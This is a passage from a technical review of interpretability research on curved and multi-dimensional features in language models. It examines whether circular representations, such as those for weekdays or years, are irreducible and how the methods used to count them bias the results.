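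However, a compact description is not evidence that a feature is irreducible. If 4,096 directions are arranged in 1,024 blocks of four, specifying four separate active directions takes about 43 bits, while specifying one active block takes 10. The saving is the same whether the four directions in a block form a single irreducible feature or represent four independent quantities that happen to be active together.

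The stable rank, which Fel and colleagues use to measure dimension, has the same limitation. It is the total variation divided by the variation along the strongest direction, so it equals 2 both for an evenly covered circle and for two independent quantities that vary equally. The figure of two to four dimensions therefore describes the size of the recovered concepts but doesn't show what share of them no rotation could split.

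Vision models may also need a different number of such features than language models, because orientation and hue wrap around and lighting varies continuously across every image. A count from a vision model would therefore be weak evidence of how common these features are in a model trained on text.

### Dictionaries of quadratic functions

A circle has a simple quadratic equation, and Dooms and Gauderis use this to search for curved shapes. Each feature in their dictionary multiplies two weighted sums of the activations, $(l\cdot x)(r\cdot x)$. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors in a circle's plane. Then

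$$(u_1\cdot x)^2 + (u_2\cdot x)^2$$

has the same value all the way around the circle. A combination of two such features can therefore respond equally to every weekday.

To find candidates, the researchers forced the dictionary to compress its features, which revealed groups of strongly interacting features. They combined the ten strongest members of each group and found the three dimensions that mattered most. This step used only the dictionary's weights, so they needed text examples only to display the shape. The results included an off-centre circle for the first digits of years and a triangle for different meanings of "new".

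The researchers inspected about 50 candidates, choosing groups with strong interactions rather than a random sample. Most concepts appeared to be linear, but roughly half showed additional nonlinear structure. The researchers judged the shapes by eye and left interventions to future work.

### Testing a shape chosen in advance

Some methods start with a named concept and labelled examples. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) compares activations with a proposed shape and measures the mismatch. In three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the mismatch rose sharply when the labels were shuffled, which is good evidence that the method doesn't impose a shape on data that lack one. The method can't show how many concepts have such shapes, because someone has to propose the concepts first.

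The same is true of Modell's method, which needs a label for each example but can measure how far a concept spreads through activation space. Besides places, he applied it to the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. A linear readout recovered some functions of the date better than others, and he could rotate the best five so that each responded mainly to particular decades. This fits the prediction that a curve makes it easier to pick out one value or range.

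His intervention also gives evidence about where such features should appear. He added the vector for a chosen year to the state at the end of a title and measured how often Llama 2 completed the release date with a year close to the chosen one. The effect peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on when the work came out, fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20 of 32. Interventions on Mistral's weekday circle faded at a similar depth, so Llama 2 may also copy the value to a later position around that depth.

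### What pushes the counts up or down

| Search | Model | Candidates examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engels and colleagues | GPT-2 | About 500 groups | Three clear circles |
| Engels and colleagues | Mistral 7B | About 2,000 groups | Two clear circles |
| Dooms and Gauderis | Qwen3-0.6B | About 50 groups with strong interactions | Roughly half had some nonlinear structure |

These results range from 0.1 to about 50 per cent. The searches counted different things, so differences between the models can hardly explain the gap. Requiring a clear, interpretable circle is much stricter than requiring some nonlinear structure, and the searches also differed in whether they started from ordinary groups or from groups chosen for their interactions.

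Fragmentation and testing one plane at a time both lower the counts. Searching a single layer misses any feature that exists only in other layers. Sparse dictionaries may also handle position codes badly, because their training penalizes features that are active on every token. If so, these searches are most likely to miss the features that are active on the largest share of tokens. Engels and colleagues did not report base-10 circles from either of their searches, though other researchers have found them for numbers in several language models. GPT-2 and Mistral may not have had these circles at the layers examined.

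Choosing ordered concepts has the opposite effect. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that structured, nonlinear shapes are "ubiquitous" in model representations. Their evidence comes from concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age and colour, placed in sentences where little else changes. This shows that such shapes are common among concepts that researchers expected to have them, but not whether they are common among the many concepts that have no natural order.

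Their plots also need a stricter comparison, such as a random walk in which each small rise in temperature moves the model's state by the same distance in a new random direction. These states would have no low-dimensional shape. But with many temperatures, the two directions of greatest variance would still account for about 76 per cent of the total, and plotting the states along them would show a smooth arch. We should therefore expect a smooth curve in such a plot from almost any representation that changes gradually.

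Besides plotting the model's states, Bhalla and colleagues moved them step by step between the averages for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the model's outputs changed smoothly. This is good evidence that the model uses these states, but it doesn't establish how many dimensions the model needs.

Separate features can also form a circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes features arranged by how often they occur together from features that encode a value because the task requires it. It places its circle of months in the first category. Counting every circle as one irreducible feature would then overstate how many such features computation produced.

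None of these figures can be used to estimate how common irreducible features are, either as a share of features or as a share of tokens. Either rate would require a random sample of features, a fixed test for irreducibility and an estimate of how many features the search misses. Researchers could estimate the misses by adding artificial circles and spheres of realistic strength to a model's real activations and checking how many the search recovers. For the share of tokens, they would also have to record how often each feature is active in ordinary text, including features that are always active, such as position.
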